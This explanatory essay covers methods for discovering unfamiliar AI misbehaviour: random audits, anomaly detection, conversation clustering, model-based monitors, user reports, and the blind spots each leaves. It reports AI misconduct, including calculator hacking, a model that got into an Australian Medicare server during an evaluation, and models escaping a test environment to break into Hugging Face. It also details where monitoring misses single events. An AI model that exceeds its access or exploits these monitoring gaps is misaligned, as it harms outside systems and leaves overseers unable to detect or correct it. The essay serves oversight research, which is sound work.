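The rate in the top row comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). Calculator hacking first appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had learned to call its search tool superficially, as if the tool were a calculator. Random audits are best suited to faults like this, which come from the model itself and can therefore appear in many users' conversations.

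A language model can read much larger samples than people can. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last reply with one from a model that OpenAI had not yet released, and ran an automated audit for unfamiliar misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments and report that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. OpenAI already knew about this fault when the test was run, so the result is weaker evidence than a new discovery.

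The researchers estimated that they could detect rates as low as about 0.003%. A sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a behaviour that common. On the invented service, however, 0.003% would be 300 sessions a day, three times the total number that involve misbehaviour.

### Looking for unusual sessions

Anomaly detection ranks sessions by how unusual they are, so that people can read the strangest first. One method turns each session into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measures how far each session is from its nearest neighbours.

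Suppose the developer reads the most unusual 0.1% of the 10 million daily sessions, which is 10,000 sessions. If a bad session is 50 times likelier than average to be in that group, the group contains about 5 of the 100 bad ones. That is one bad session for every 2,000 reviewed, compared with one in 100,000 for a random audit. The other 9,995 sessions are innocent and might come from people who write in rare languages, paste in damaged files or invent their own games.

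With about the same number of reviews, the invented monitor at its middle threshold finds 80 bad sessions, while the anomaly search finds five. The search could still be worthwhile if one of those five reveals a new kind of misbehaviour that the monitor can then be trained to find.

The factor of 50 is invented and may be optimistic, because misbehaviour often looks ordinary. An agent that deletes the wrong branches issues the same commands as thousands of agents that delete the right ones. When a fault appears in thousands of sessions after an update, those sessions resemble one another, so a distance measure may rate them as normal.

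Anomaly detection has a poor record in computer security. Erbacher writes that none of the data-mining detectors popular around 2000 proved viable, because they raised too many false alarms. He recommends studying false alarms as closely as real attacks and looking for ways to remove repeated alerts automatically. He cites a survey of security executives in which 64% of alerts were redundant. Grouping such alerts would let an analyst dismiss many with one decision.

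### Grouping similar conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to group whole conversations. It works in five steps:

1. A language model summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for.
2. The system turns the summaries into embeddings and sorts them into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest cluster centre.
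3. A more capable model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description.
4. The system arranges the clusters under broader headings.
5. An analyst explores the headings or a map of the clusters, which can be coloured by growth rate or by safety score.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so covering 10 million would have cost about $4,900 at 2024 prices. In tests on synthetic conversations, the system assigned 94% of ordinary ones and 84% of harmful ones to the right broad topic.

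Clio found one large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a monitor that scored them one at a time would have had nothing to flag. Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. Another cluster led to a group of accounts all using the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play.

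Anthropic also ran Clio before the 2024 US elections to look for unforeseen harms. Most of the activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited. This wider search mainly found known categories of misuse.

The system also revealed errors in Anthropic's existing classifiers. A language model rated how concerning 500,000 conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. The researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so this method can't reveal errors that the model and the classifiers share.

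Grouping works much better for repeated behaviour than for single events. K-means puts every conversation into some cluster, so a single bad conversation ends up among harmless ones. If a cluster has 99 conversations rated 1 and one rated 5, its average is 1.04, and its title will describe the other 99. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. But if a thousand conversations follow the same pattern, they may form a cluster of their own, and an analyst can notice them all by reading one title.

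### What a minimum cluster size hides

When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, the system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts, so that no description points to an identifiable person or small group. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which describes an attack that extracts private information from such descriptions, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. That minimum would remove a cluster of 40 similar attempts at misuse. A minimum number of accounts would remove even 500 attempts if they all came from one person.

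Sampling makes the minimum harder to reach. If the developer analyses 1 million of the invented service's 10 million daily sessions, a pattern has to occur about 500 times a day to contribute 50 sessions to the sample. All 100 bad sessions together would contribute about 10.

Anthropic turns the minimum off for safety investigations and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. The minimum therefore hides small patterns mainly from other employees and the public.

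*Urania* (2025) describes a later system for summarising conversations with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one record can affect the output. This limit also makes the system unsuitable for finding single events, such as one person's attempt to build a weapon, because one person's conversation can barely change the published summary.

### Asking a language model to report anything concerning

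A language model can instead be told to assess users or conversations one by one and report harms that nobody listed. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic did this for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model condenses each exchange to a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and reports what the person seems to be doing and what harm might result. This can expose a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, even though each click on its own could be part of a software test.

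The instructions describe certain harms but also tell the model to flag overtly harmful use that they don't mention. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the instructions don't explicitly cover. This is good evidence that a general model can detect harms its instructions don't list. But explosives are a widely known danger, so it is little evidence that a model can detect harms that nobody has described anywhere.

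Staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues also measured the precision and recall of the final flags but did not publish the results. In another test of monitors for agents that operate computers, *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found an average accuracy of 72%, which alone does not give a false-positive rate. Hierarchical summaries improved accuracy by at most 4%.

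*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used people's reactions to guide the search. Language models looked through ChatGPT conversations for users who were becoming frustrated or upset, then judged, without a list of expected faults, whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the reaction. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to delete only some cells. The request was ambiguous, and the mistake became clear only when the user complained about the lost data.

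Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's written rules for its models. Searching these conversations helps find common faults, but if a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, doubling the rate only raises it to 1 in 50,000. The signal is also poorly suited to finding misuse, because a user who gets the dangerous help they wanted has no reason to be upset. The judges did find one apparent scam, in which a user wanted help with messages begging someone for a gift card, but only because they classified the pleas in the messages as the user's own distress.

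Sheahan tested the judges on a mixture of real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke faults, with a higher proportion of bad cases than normal traffic contains. Newer models had higher F1 scores, mainly because they found more of the faults. The article gives no false-positive rate, so readers cannot calculate what share of the judges' reports would be correct on ordinary traffic.

A broad instruction probably raises the false-positive rate. Suppose a model that checks for one kind of harm wrongly reports 0.05% of innocent sessions. If it checks for 20 kinds, with the same error rate for each and independent errors, it wrongly reports about 1%. On the invented service, false reports rise from 5,000 to about 100,000 a day. An instruction to report anything concerning sets no limit on the kinds of harm and leaves the model to decide what counts as concerning.

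The developer can ask for a severity score and read only the most serious reports, but this works only if the model scores unfamiliar harms accurately. The developer can also cluster the reports, as Sheahan did, and read a description of each cluster. That makes 100,000 reports manageable, but a single real case may again be missed among similar-looking false ones.

### Traffic outside the search

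None of these methods can find misbehaviour in traffic they never process. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors chatted with its models to provide feedback. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and the recording of flags, so anyone looking for misuse afterwards had to go back to the raw transcripts.

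Developers also leave out some traffic to save money. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives sampling rates for monitors that check the company's internal traffic after the event. One monitor reads all of the model's output from common agent set-ups but only 5% of some other output that involves tools. Another reads 25% of the tool calls most likely to have serious effects in common coding agents. A behaviour that occurs hundreds of times will almost certainly appear in a 5% sample, but a single event has a 95% chance of being left out.

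### Reports from users, staff and outsiders

People affected by misbehaviour sometimes know things the transcript does not show, for example that a deleted file was the only copy. They can report a harm without knowing its category. Besides automatic monitoring, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists informal monitoring by employees during their normal work and a way for outside users to report problems.

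Reports can also be mostly false alarms. If 1 in 10,000 innocent sessions on the invented service led to a mistaken report, the developer would receive about 1,000 of them a day. If people also reported 10 of the 100 bad sessions, only about 1% of reports would concern real misbehaviour. Some harms would rarely be reported, because people who misuse a model do not report themselves and their victims may not know that a model was involved.

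Outside researchers usually can't search a company's private traffic, but they can use public conversations to look for faults in its models. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The estimates of misbehaviour were less accurate than those from private traffic but still informative. OpenAI says these older prompts can reveal faults specific to a new model. They are less likely to reveal new kinds of misuse, which may involve requests unlike any in the collection.

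### How OpenAI discovered the Medicare access

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model gained access to an Australian government server that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The model made the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). reporter.gr's *Νέο καμπανάκι για την ΤΝ*, a Greek news report, adds that the model was looking for information about Australia in an internal evaluation. OpenAI said the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

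In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident led OpenAI to review earlier training and evaluation activity, and the review uncovered the Medicare access. OpenAI says it discovered the access in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened. It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

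According to OpenAI, a search of old records prompted by a different incident uncovered the access. It happened during an evaluation, so the case does not show how well monitors work on customers' traffic. Australia learned of the access from OpenAI, which shows that an organisation whose system a model has entered may not provide a quick warning.

News of an incident at one company can also lead another to search its own records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that OpenAI's disclosure of the July escape prompted Anthropic to investigate. Anthropic reported incidents of its own on 30 July, then added a new classifier and expanded its offline monitoring.

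### From a discovery to a known category

To turn a discovery into a known category, a developer first has to confirm what happened and describe it broadly enough to cover similar cases. Past traffic may contain earlier examples, if the developer kept it. The developer then adds the category to a monitor like any other, through rules or training examples. Williams and colleagues add each important new behaviour to their list and write a fixed set of instructions for a language model that grades replies for it. Using the same instructions before and after a release lets them compare how often the behaviour occurs.

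Even when a category of misbehaviour is known, estimates of how common it will be can still be inaccurate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate in real use was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service.

When a harm repeats, the delay determines how many cases occur before the monitor can help. Suppose a new kind of misbehaviour occurs twice a day, the developer discovers it after 60 days, and building and testing a monitor takes another 14. By then, 148 cases have occurred. A monitor with 90% recall will catch 1.8 a day on average from then on, so the discovery is still valuable.

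A new category created after an incident comes too late to prevent it and helps only if a person or model tries the same thing again. Finding the misbehaviour early can still limit the damage, because the victim can change stolen passwords, close the security hole and save records before they are deleted. Preventing the first case requires safeguards that work without recognising the misbehaviour, such as cutting off a test environment's access to outside systems. After its own incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on one such safeguard, the configuration of the test environment, and needed several.
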